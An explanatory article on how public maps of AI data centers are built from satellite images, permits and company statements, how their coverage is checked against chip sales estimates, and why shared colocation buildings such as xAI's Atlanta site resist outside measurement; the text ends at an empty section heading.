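# What open-source maps of AI data centers miss: colocation, converted buildings and distributed sites

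## How AI data centers are mapped from public evidence

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or facility operator, that runs chips specialized for AI. These may be graphics processors (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, or a company's own design, such as Google's TPU. AI developers use the chips to train models and answer customers' requests. No complete public register of these buildings exists, so outsiders have pieced together most of what they know from satellite images, permits, company statements and news reports.

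Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on AI, runs one of the most detailed of these maps. It opened with 13 large US sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It has since grown to 96 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the map's coverage at a little under half of the world's deployed AI computing as of December 3, 2026.

Such a map is possible because AI chips produce so much heat. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Operators pipe liquid over metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. The chillers and towers usually sit on the roof or beside the building and are large enough to count from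 above.

### Who stands behind a building

Many companies that own AI chips do not own the buildings that house them. Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in a data center that another company owns or operates. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines a colocation operator as one that sells "space, security, network access, power and cooling capacity" to customers who install and manage their own servers. It uses a separate term, co-hosting, for operators that also supply the servers.

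In an invented example, a landlord called Harbor Halls owns a building with four data halls. Northlight leases one hall and fills it with 5,000 AI chips that it has bought, so it is both tenant and chip owner. Northlight is a GPU cloud company, meaning its main business is renting out AI chips, and it rents all 5,000 to the user, an AI developer called Quill. A bank, an insurer and a hospital group keep ordinary servers in the other three halls, so this is a multi-tenant building.

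One company can also hold all of these roles. Google, for example, can build a campus, fill it with its own chips and train its own models there. The roles can also be divided among more companies. If Northlight had leased its chips from a finance company, the tenant and the chip owner would be different firms.

Different maps record different parts of this chain. Each Epoch AI record has fields for the users and for the chip owner, who is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility", but none for the landlord. Industry directories record the landlord but not the chip owner or users. According to Data Center Map's *About our Data*, data center operators add their own listings to the directory as a form of marketing, so Harbor Halls would probably appear there and Quill would not. Tracing the whole chain requires joining the two kinds of record, which often share only an address.

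### Discovery

Epoch AI divides its work into discovery, research and analysis. Discovery mostly starts from text in company announcements, news outlets, social media posts, other databases and Epoch's own older list of GPU clusters. Sometimes the text names only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. The team also comes across new sites next to ones it is already studying.

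It makes sense to start the search with written sources. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst judges satellite images useful for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes searching state environmental permits for backup generators, which turns up projects whose developers work through obscurely named holding companies.

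Epoch AI also leaves some sites out by choice. It ranks candidates mostly by computing capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States. With some exceptions, it covers only data centers that start operating in 2024 or later, and it adds planned ones only after construction has begun. The date rule may exclude an older building that a tenant refits for AI, even if the site is well known in the industry.

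Other maps use different criteria for what to include. Data Center Map had 13,525 listings in the version of its page that gives a count, and a power figure for 5,010 of them. It lists campuses, multi-tenant buildings and the individual facilities inside them as separate types. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 "hyperscale" facilities, the largest class of data center, using commercial records and building footprints, and checked the results against satellite images. Based on a comparison with international energy statistics, the paper estimates that these facilities account for 56% to 82% of the electricity that US hyperscale sites use. Both sources cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, so neither can be used as a map of AI chips.

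### Research

Once a site is on the list, the researchers try to work out what is there and whose it is. High-resolution satellite images, at about 30 centimeters per pixel or finer, let them identify the cooling units and count the fans on each. Backup generators look like rows of plain boxes along the building, and the substation looks like a gray yard of electrical gear. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Images taken over time also show when the land was cleared, when the roof went on and when the building was finished. Ordinary satellite images can't show the chips and racks under the roof or who rents the space.

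Permits fill part of that gap. Backup generators usually burn diesel and pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit. The application may include the facility's address, owner, blueprints and number of generators. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2024) issued one such permit to QTS Investment Properties Manassas, LLC, a company of the data center landlord QTS. An equipment list from the department includes 92 generators yet to be constructed, of 2,500 kilowatts each, or 230 MW in total. Generator capacity often matches a site's peak demand, so it is a useful check on size, but Epoch AI warns that it can also be far lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Plans also change after a permit is issued, and some local governments put no documents online.

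For chips and users, researchers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Crusoe, a data center developer, gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs of one Texas campus in an annual report. Statements like that are valuable and uneven in quality. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of a new site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists analyst compared this with an image from April 3, in which the foundations were still unfinished, and with later ones, in which the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. (Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the analyst allows.)

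AI developers and the companies that rent them computing power often keep the site-level details of their contracts secret. Epoch AI therefore labels its identification of each owner and user as confident, likely or speculative. It lists a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and users for 71. Those counts include speculative entries, so the share of sites with a well-established user is lower than 74%.

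### Analysis: two ways to size a site

The most important quantity here is IT power, the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and networking, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment or the chips.

The cooling method starts from the fact that nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, which something has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area, and gives the heat that one unit can remove. Then:

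IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

To estimate IT power, total chiller capacity is divided by the cooling overhead, because the chillers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. If Harbor Halls had 20 chillers of 1.5 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.2 (invented figures), its IT power would be 20 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 25 MW.

When the number of chips is known, a different formula applies:

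IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The factor of 1.14 covers the remaining IT equipment, and Epoch AI took it from expert advice and an Nvidia reference design. If each of Northlight's 5,000 chips accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of server power, their total IT power is about 8 MW. Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the chillers serve all four halls and the AI chips fill only one.

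Epoch AI considers the chip method more trustworthy, but it seldom has a chip count, so in most cases it uses the formula in reverse to estimate the number of chips from IT power. This requires the chip type, which it usually infers from the owner and the date. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two recent TPU generations. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance, by dividing the site's peak operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The multiplier for converting IT power to total facility power also depends on the company, with a default of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

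According to Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 25 MW, that range is roughly 18 to 35 MW, and one estimate in five is further off. Product specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in cooling capacity, but the model's estimates were very close in the two cases where the true capacity was available, and between 77% and 118% of other reference values. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so matching them is weaker evidence of accuracy. Cross-checking helps more, as with the buildings of one large Texas campus, where the team had six separate estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

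The factor of 1.4 applies only to electrical capacity, not to the type of chip, the share of the building that runs AI, or the name of the user. It also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower formula to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard building has no obvious external fans, and the cooling model does not cover it.

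### Omission, misattribution and wrong sizing

A map can be wrong about Harbor Halls in several ways. One is to omit the building. This happens at the discovery stage, either because no news story or database led anyone there or because the site fell below the threshold for inclusion. An omission can only lower the estimated total.

Misattribution arises during research and means that the map includes a site but its owner or user is wrong or unknown. The air permit names Harbor, a press release may mention Northlight, and Quill's contract is private, so a researcher who has only the permit could easily list Harbor as the owner of chips it never bought. Such an error may not change the world total, but it credits one company with computing that belongs to another.

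Wrong sizing is an error of analysis that misstates a site's AI capacity. For example, someone might correctly estimate from the chillers that a building has 25 MW of IT power, but wrongly assume that AI uses all of it. They would conclude that the building holds about 15,700 chips when it holds 5,000, an overestimate by a factor of about three.

One of these errors can also cause another. Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner, so misidentifying the owner can produce a wrong number even when the cooling estimate is sound.

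### Uncatalogued, unseen or concealed

Maps miss sites for several reasons, most of them unrelated to secrecy. Some sites are uncatalogued, meaning that the usual method could find them but nobody has entered them yet. Epoch AI expects many of these to be below 100 MW. Sites of that size attract less news coverage, but together they could account for a significant amount of computing.

An analyst can have a sharp image of the right building and still be unable to tell that it houses AI chips, because the cooling equipment is indoors or looks like that on any office block. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW when nobody is trying to hide them, but acknowledges that this number rests on a single analysis. The Federation of American Scientists analyst is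 more doubtful, even about much larger sites. The two views may be compatible, since it is easier to judge whether a given building is a data center than to search a whole country for one.

A site is concealed when someone takes steps to keep others from finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze this case separately and conclude that one cannot fully rule out actively concealed facilities, even well above 10 MW. Ordinary business confidentiality is different. If Harbor keeps its tenants' names out of the press, it is protecting a commercial secret about a building that anyone can drive past. Holding companies are a borderline case because they hide the developer's name, often only temporarily, but leave the permit on file. Concealment requires intent, and a site's absence from a database is not evidence that anyone meant to hide it.

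More staff time will reduce the number of uncatalogued sites. Finding unseen sites needs a different kind of evidence, such as leases or sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten look to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to counter deliberate concealment.

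## Comparing mapped sites with chip sales

From a list of known sites alone, nobody can tell how many are missing. Chip sales help, because a chip adds to its maker's revenue even if no outsider ever finds the building it went to. If Nvidia made Northlight's 5,000 chips, they are in Nvidia's accounts whether or not Harbor Halls is on any map. The best available test of a map is therefore a division:

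coverage = AI capacity at mapped sites / AI capacity of all installed chips

Mapped capacity and total capacity in service are both measured in H100-equivalents. The total comes from estimates of all chips sold, minus those sold too recently to be in service. Mapped capacity is also an estimate, and overestimates can make the map look more complete than it is. For example, if the map lists 15,700 AI chips at Harbor Halls when the site has only 5,000, the extra 10,700 offset an equal number of real chips in a building nobody has found.

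### Counting the chips sold

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but rarely the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that number for its chip sales dataset. It starts with the revenue, which was $111.0 billion for the nine months to October 2025, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia told investors about each product. Then it divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

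Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said publicly that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is roughly 7% below Huang's, a small error compared with the others in this test.

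Other companies' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of their production cost. For the Chinese company Huawei, it relies on analysts' volume estimates. It is least sure of its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips, which draws on one disclosure from Amazon, limited analyst coverage and the size of some large Trainium data centers. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

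The total leaves out some smaller chip designers, which makes it too low, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, which makes it too high. Both effects are probably minor. The designers that Epoch AI covers account for the large majority of AI computing, and sales have grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the stock.

### From sold to installed

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a chip takes one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running at that date. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were. A map showing 4 million H100-equivalents would cover 25% of the running total in the first case and 33% in the second.

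There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use. CoreWeave, the largest GPU cloud company, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it was installing chips within weeks of getting access to a finished building. But for many chips the delay starts earlier, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, which still has to build the server and ship it. Technical problems can also cause delays across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months.

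Using one typical delay for all chips can also skew the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are installed almost immediately. The typical delay is a year, but subtracting a full year of sales would leave out that year's chips that were already in use. In a fast-growing market, those chips make up much of the installed stock, so the estimate of installed chips would be too low and the maps' coverage would look too high.

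### Coverage since March 2025

Epoch AI has published a coverage estimate for each stage of its mapping work. The earliest is for an older dataset of GPU clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That dataset relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports, and it included any system that, when it started up, had at least 1% of the computing performance of the world's leading system. The later estimates are for the current map of data centers.

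| Date | What Epoch AI had mapped | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPU clusters (the older dataset) | 10–20% |
| November 2025 | 13 US sites, with 2.5 million of about 15 million H100-equivalents | about 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 sites | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | just under 100 sites | 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) |

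These numbers are not directly comparable. In November 2025, Epoch AI divided the total for the 13 sites by all chips delivered to customers, installed or not. (The rounded figures give 17%.) Chipmakers had sold only about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of that year, so the 13 sites probably held closer to a fifth of the chips then in service. The March 2026 figure, from the analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, seems to allow for the delay between sale and installation, since its total of 20.2 million is close to what chipmakers had sold one quarter earlier.

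Most of the rise in coverage came between March and September 2026, when Epoch AI expanded the project, according to its *AI data centers*. Coverage rises only when mapped capacity grows faster than world capacity, which roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, coverage would fall from 46% to about 15% in a year if mapped capacity stayed fixed. Leaving out planned sites until construction starts doesn't affect current coverage, but in practice it means the map shows only the next two or three years of growth.

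The size of the map also changes from week to week. One version of the index page lists 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and a later one from Epoch AI lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW. Half of that increase comes from Colossus 2 in Memphis, which was already on the list and grew from 946 to 1,246 MW. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to how complete the map is.

### The interval around 46%

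At 46% coverage, unmapped AI capacity is about 1.2 times mapped capacity. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the true coverage being between 30% and 79%. Unmapped capacity would be about 2.3 times mapped capacity at 30% coverage, and about 0.3 times at 79%.

Epoch AI keeps the calculation behind the interval in a code notebook, but the published uncertainties of the inputs produce a range about that wide. This estimate assumes that chip sales are off by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. For the delay, it uses Epoch AI's model of Google's chips, in which 69% are in service, with a range of 55% to 88%, or a factor of about 1.25 in either direction. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.6, which gives a range of roughly 29% to 73% around the 46% estimate.

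This is only a rough reconstruction. The error in total sales is probably smaller than the error for a single type of chip, and the reconstruction leaves out errors in the sizes of the mapped sites. Those errors are substantial for one site, but many of them should cancel across nearly 100 sites. Mistakes that affect all sites at once, such as a wrong figure for the power a server needs per chip, would not cancel. Most of the uncertainty about coverage seems to come from the sales estimates, so better satellite images would do little to reduce it.

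### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's chip owners dataset assigns sold chips to the companies that own them but doesn't locate the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide purchases among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, then compares the result with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025, because a constant share would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's budget was going to Nvidia during an AI building boom. It also adds 3% to 6% to the five companies' chip counts, since they pay less per chip than other buyers. The dataset assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

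Epoch AI finds by this method that the five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the rest belongs to dozens of GPU cloud companies and to national projects outside the United States, but no full breakdown exists.

If the five giants still own about 71%, everyone else owns about 29%. The gap in the map is 54%, so at least 25 percentage points of it, nearly half, must be chips that belong to the giants. Obscure GPU cloud companies can't explain the whole gap unless coverage is near the top of its interval.

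The same division works for single companies. A table from Epoch AI with observations up to late May 2026 gives the capacity of each mapped site at various dates. Adding up the sites it credits to a company, and dividing by what Epoch AI thinks that company had in service at the end of 2025, gives these shares:

| Chip owner | In service, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | At mapped sites | Share located |
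|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.4 million | 0.94 million | 27% |
| Meta | 1.7 million | 0.26 million | 15% |
| CoreWeave | 0.78 million | 0.04 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 million | 0.55 million | 100% |

The shares are probably higher now, because the whole map's share was about 26% when Epoch AI compiled the table. Meta's share is especially sensitive to the date. Its Prometheus site in Ohio grew from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026, and Meta's share would be 34% with the later value.

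Most of CoreWeave's fleet was in buildings missing from the map. Its 5% share could be too low because some of its chips may be at mapped sites with no named owner, but the only such US site with any capacity at the end of 2025 held about 61,000 H100-equivalents. Counting all of those as CoreWeave's would raise the share only to 13%. Sites credited to other companies could hold a few more of its chips.

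SpaceXAI's 100% is not evidence that the map is complete, because Epoch AI takes the company's chip holdings from the map. The estimate of Amazon's chips also draws partly on Amazon's mapped sites. The map, in turn, uses the chip owners dataset to infer which chips a site contains, though Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of that dataset for this purpose.

These loops barely affect the world coverage figure. Epoch AI gets the Nvidia total from revenue, so it doesn't change when chips move from one owner to another. The loops could affect the Trainium total more, but Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, which is less than 5% of all chips sold by the end of 2025.

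### Who uses the chips

A third dataset estimates how much computing power is available to five leading AI developers. This differs from how much they own, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as everyone else. Reported spending on cloud computing gives almost the same number. The estimate for Anthropic has a weaker starting point, a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates the share of that capacity that uses Amazon's Trainium chips, largely from one mapped Amazon campus in Indiana, and arrives at 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

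Google DeepMind (1.6 million) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (1.0 million) share their parent companies' chips with advertising, recommendation systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI has to guess the split, so its range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.6 million. SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million, mostly at its two mapped sites in Memphis.

Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in service. Assuming a longer delay of two quarters reduces the total in service to 12 million and also lowers the figures for DeepMind and Meta, so the share rises to just under half. Epoch AI also concluded in May 2026 that the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

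Even a complete list of the leading developers' sites would therefore have left out more than half of the AI chips then in service. Epoch AI suggests that these other chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and software for areas such as robotics, biology and video.

### What could fill the gap

The coverage test shows how large the gap is, but not where the unmapped chips are or whether anyone is hiding them. It treats a chip in a rented hall in Virginia the same as one in a crate at a server factory or one smuggled into China, as long as each is in the installed total but not on the map. Choosing among these explanations requires other evidence, which is uneven.

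Epoch AI itself stresses small sites as a possible explanation for the gap. The mapped sites average about 160 MW of IT power. If unmapped chips use power as efficiently as mapped ones, the gap amounts to about 18 GW, which would take about 370 sites of 50 MW each. Across the coverage interval, the number of sites ranges from about 80 to 730. Sites in this size range are common. Half of the 403 US hyperscale facilities in the study by Guidi and colleagues have a total power capacity of 36 MW or less. But not all of those run AI, and Epoch AI would merge some neighboring ones, because its rule of thumb is to count buildings less than 10 km apart as a single site. Hundreds of small AI sites are therefore plausible, but this comparison doesn't show that they exist.

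The map's 2024 cutoff is the main reason older buildings are missing. If they hold only old chips, leaving them out omits little of the world's stock. That stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold before then made up only about a third of the total by year's end, and chips from before 2024 made up even less. But owners can also put new chips into old buildings, some of which have no cooling equipment visible to satellites. This could explain Google's 27%, but it could equally be that Google had many newer sites that Epoch AI hadn't yet entered. The sales data can't distinguish between these explanations.

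Coverage is thinner outside the United States, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites there. The spring 2026 table has one site in China, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers had officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, not counting Huawei's chips. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to national computing projects, which it calls sovereign AI, and says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. None of those five countries has a site in the table. Some of the chips may have arrived too late to be running by spring 2026, but probably not most of them.

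Chips awaiting installation may account for another part of the gap. Epoch AI already subtracts a typical installation delay, so these chips add to the gap only if the real delay is longer. At the end of 2025, the difference between a one-quarter and a two-quarter delay was 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total sold. This part of the gap would close without anyone discovering new sites, because the chips are not yet running in any data center.

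Smuggling may account for a small part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that buyers smuggled between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. That would be 1.5% to 8% of all chips sold by the end of 2025. Signs of this trade include reports of black-market sales, a US indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, and an allegation that the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. Smuggled chips may end up in ordinary buildings, since the buyer has to disguise the shipment but not necessarily the data center.

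## Satellite images of shared colocation buildings

Some of the AI chips missing from maps are in buildings that are clearly visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists study illustrates what chillers look like from above with pictures of two colocation buildings, one belonging to Digital Realty in Chicago and the other to Equinix in Slough, England. An analyst could count the chillers and estimate each building's IT power, but would still not know how many customers share the building or whether any of them runs AI.

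### Why the load can't be divided from outside

In a typical multi-tenant building, tenants share the landlord's cooling equipment. A water loop carries heat from the halls to one group of chillers on the roof, so the same chillers remove heat from AI servers and a bank's servers. Tenants also share the backup generators and the substation. A landlord may give a large tenant its own cooling units, but no outside marking shows which tenant they serve.

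An image therefore puts a limit on a sum:

IT power used by tenant 1 + tenant 2 + tenant 3 + … ≤ IT power of the building

At Harbor Halls, an invented example, the chillers imply an upper limit of 25 MW. Northlight's AI chips use 8 MW of that, but the building would look the same from above if they used 2 MW or 20 MW. The limit can still rule out larger deployments. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 145 MW of IT power, so they can't all be at Harbor Halls.

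Backup equipment makes even a shared building's total load harder to estimate from satellite images. QTS (2024) offers power arrangements at one of its Atlanta buildings that range from N+1 (one unit more than the load needs) to 2N (two complete sets). If tenants choose different levels, the amount of backup equipment doesn't rise in proportion to the number of servers.

### xAI's chips at 1025 Jefferson Street

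QTS has a large campus in Atlanta on the site of a 1950s Sears distribution center. *Atlanta rapidly grows data center footprint amid fervent competition* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2022) describes the campus as multi-tenant, and QTS was still leasing space there to a variety of companies in November 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). The older of the campus's first two buildings had more than 200 customers in 2013, according to QTS (2013).

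The second building, at 1025 Jefferson Street, opened in 2020. Data Center Map's *QTS Atlanta 1 DC2* lists the space QTS leases there, from shared racks and partial cabinets to whole suites. At the opening, CommercialSearch's *QTS Debuts 2nd Atlanta Data Center* reported that QTS had two anchor tenants and that two existing hyperscale customers had committed to a combined 16 MW, but it did not name any of the four.

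One AI tenant is known because it wanted a tax break. *Elon Musk's xAI is buying equipment* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the social network X had rented space on the campus for more than a decade. In 2023, X planned to buy AI equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars and asked Develop Fulton, the county's economic development agency, for a property tax discount. The agency approved the $700 million project in January 2024. Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined the deal later, and the parties completed the agreement the day after Christmas.

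Documents submitted to the agency listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* takes these numbers from a Business Insider report and tentatively puts the start of operations around February 2025. Such filings are good evidence of what the companies bought for the site but weaker evidence that every chip is installed and running.

With a chip count, the formula for IT power needs only the server power per chip. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, which comes to 1.275 kilowatts per chip. For the eight-chip DGX A100, NVIDIA (2020) gives 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.8125 per chip. Adding 14% for the remaining IT equipment gives:

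IT power = (11,000 × 1.275 kW + 1,448 × 0.8125 kW) × 1.14

= (14,025 kW + 1,176.5 kW) × 1.14

= 17,330 kW, or about 17.3 MW

Epoch AI publishes an estimate of 17 MW. The calculation assumes that the companies' servers draw about as much power as Nvidia's own, and it uses maximum power, so the everyday load is probably lower. An error in the number of A100s would matter little, because they account for only about 8% of the server power and 4% of the total computing capacity of roughly 11,500 H100-equivalents.

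None of this information came from satellite images of the roof. Epoch AI's record lists the cooling type as "unknown" and doesn't attribute the building's cooling to xAI alone. It reports no significant change to the building in August 2025 or July 2026, but that is weak evidence that the cluster stayed the same. If QTS had already installed enough cooling for a full building, xAI could have doubled its chips, replaced them or moved them out without any visible work outside. The 17 MW in the 2026 entry is carried forward from the filings.

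The division is unclear even between Musk's own companies. X and xAI both bought equipment, and Mathews could not establish whether they run separate work or share the computers. The agency's chairman, Kwanza Hall, said that xAI had talked of using the center at least partly to train its language model, Grok, but that this could change. X's lease on the campus is older than the building, so some of its ordinary servers may be in a neighboring building.

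### Crediting the whole building to one tenant

QTS's *Atlanta Data Center Campus* lists 72 MW of "critical power", the industry's term for power available to customers' equipment, at 1025 Jefferson Street. Data Center Map and CommercialSearch list the same number, though both probably got it from QTS. xAI's 17.3 MW is about 24% of the building's total.

An analyst who knew only that xAI was in the building, and attributed all the capacity there to xAI, would overestimate the company's share by a factor of about four. Estimating from the substations would make the error larger, because they supply the whole campus. QTS's *Atlanta 1* lists four buildings with a combined capacity of at least 278 MW.

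| What the analyst credits to xAI | IT power | Multiple of xAI's estimated load |
|---|---|---|
| The chips in the filings | 17.3 MW | 1 |
| All of 1025 Jefferson Street | 72 MW | 4.2 |
| That building and its older neighbor | 142 MW | 8.2 |
| The whole campus | 278 MW | 16 |

If H100s filled the Atlanta campus, it would hold about 190,000 of them and look nearly as large as Colossus 1, xAI's Memphis site, which has roughly 200,000 GPUs.

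A wrong guess about the chips increases the error. Epoch AI estimates that a Microsoft site filled with Nvidia's newer B200s has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while a site filled with H100s has about 690. Assuming that 1025 Jefferson Street is filled with B200s gives about 87,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the estimate from the filings.

Better measurement of the building wouldn't solve this. Even an analyst who knew how much power all the other tenants used couldn't find xAI's share by subtracting their total from an estimate based on the chillers. Epoch AI's usual margin is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so an estimate of 72 MW has a range of 51 to 101 MW. An error at either end of that range would exceed xAI's entire load.

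Floor area is no better as a guide, because power density can differ widely even between buildings with the same landlord. The older of the two Jefferson Street buildings has 531,000 square feet of data center space for a little over 70 MW, or about 130 watts per square foot. The newer one has 240,000 square feet for 72 MW, or 300 watts per square foot. Guidi and colleagues use floor area to predict the capacity of hyperscale sites for which no power figure is available, which is reasonable across hundreds of standardized buildings. Dividing either Jefferson Street building's capacity among its tenants by floor space would also require assuming that an AI tenant draws no more power per square foot than a bank.

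### What repeated, drone and thermal images add

Repeated images are most useful while a building is going up. The Federation of American Scientists study followed Khazna's site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates from May 2024 to November 2025. In October 2024, Khazna had said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The images showed that this was not feasible, and by April 2025 the company had moved the first phase to December 2026. The study also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner plans, which could help establish the capacity of each hall but not who will rent it.

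Images can work well when one company occupies the site, as in the study's second case, Colossus. They showed three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two, 8 MW and 150 MW, and the analyst inferred that the third had roughly the same capacity as the 150 MW one because it was about as large. This broadly matched the utility's statements that it already supplied 150 MW and would supply another 150 MW. The same reasoning at Jefferson Street would give the capacity of the whole campus, which is full of unrelated customers. Even at single-company sites, a nearby substation may belong to something else, according to the study.

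According to the study, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The study argues that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Atlanta case fits both views, since the chip count came from documents and the images could at best have given a total for the building.

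Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out whether a site is operating and exactly what cooling and power equipment it has. In a shared building, this would improve the estimate of the building's total but not of each tenant's share.

Thermal images from satellites could show how much of that total is in use. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells these images, released one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel is 3.5 meters across. According to SatVu, heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors it can detect when a data center starts operating, sometimes weeks before an announcement.

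These are a vendor's claims, and neither publication compares the heat in an image with a metered load. The Rockdale image was about two years old, although SatVu described it as "near-real-time". The satellite HotSat-1 took it before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite stopped operating in December 2023.

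A successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit on March 30, 2026, and a sales page for its data, UP42's *SatVu*, shows an image of a data center in Abilene, Texas. Independent research is at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists study and a university poster, *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025), both recommend future work on thermal imaging.

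If the method works as advertised, it could lower the upper limit on one tenant's power use in a shared building. For example, if thermal images showed that 1025 Jefferson Street was running at 40 MW, xAI could be using at most 40 MW there, down from 72. A sudden rise of 17 MW might suggest that a large new cluster had started up, but the heat leaves through common chillers, so another tenant could be responsible. Rockdale is a much easier test because the whole site belongs to one mining company.

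### Whole buildings and rented rows

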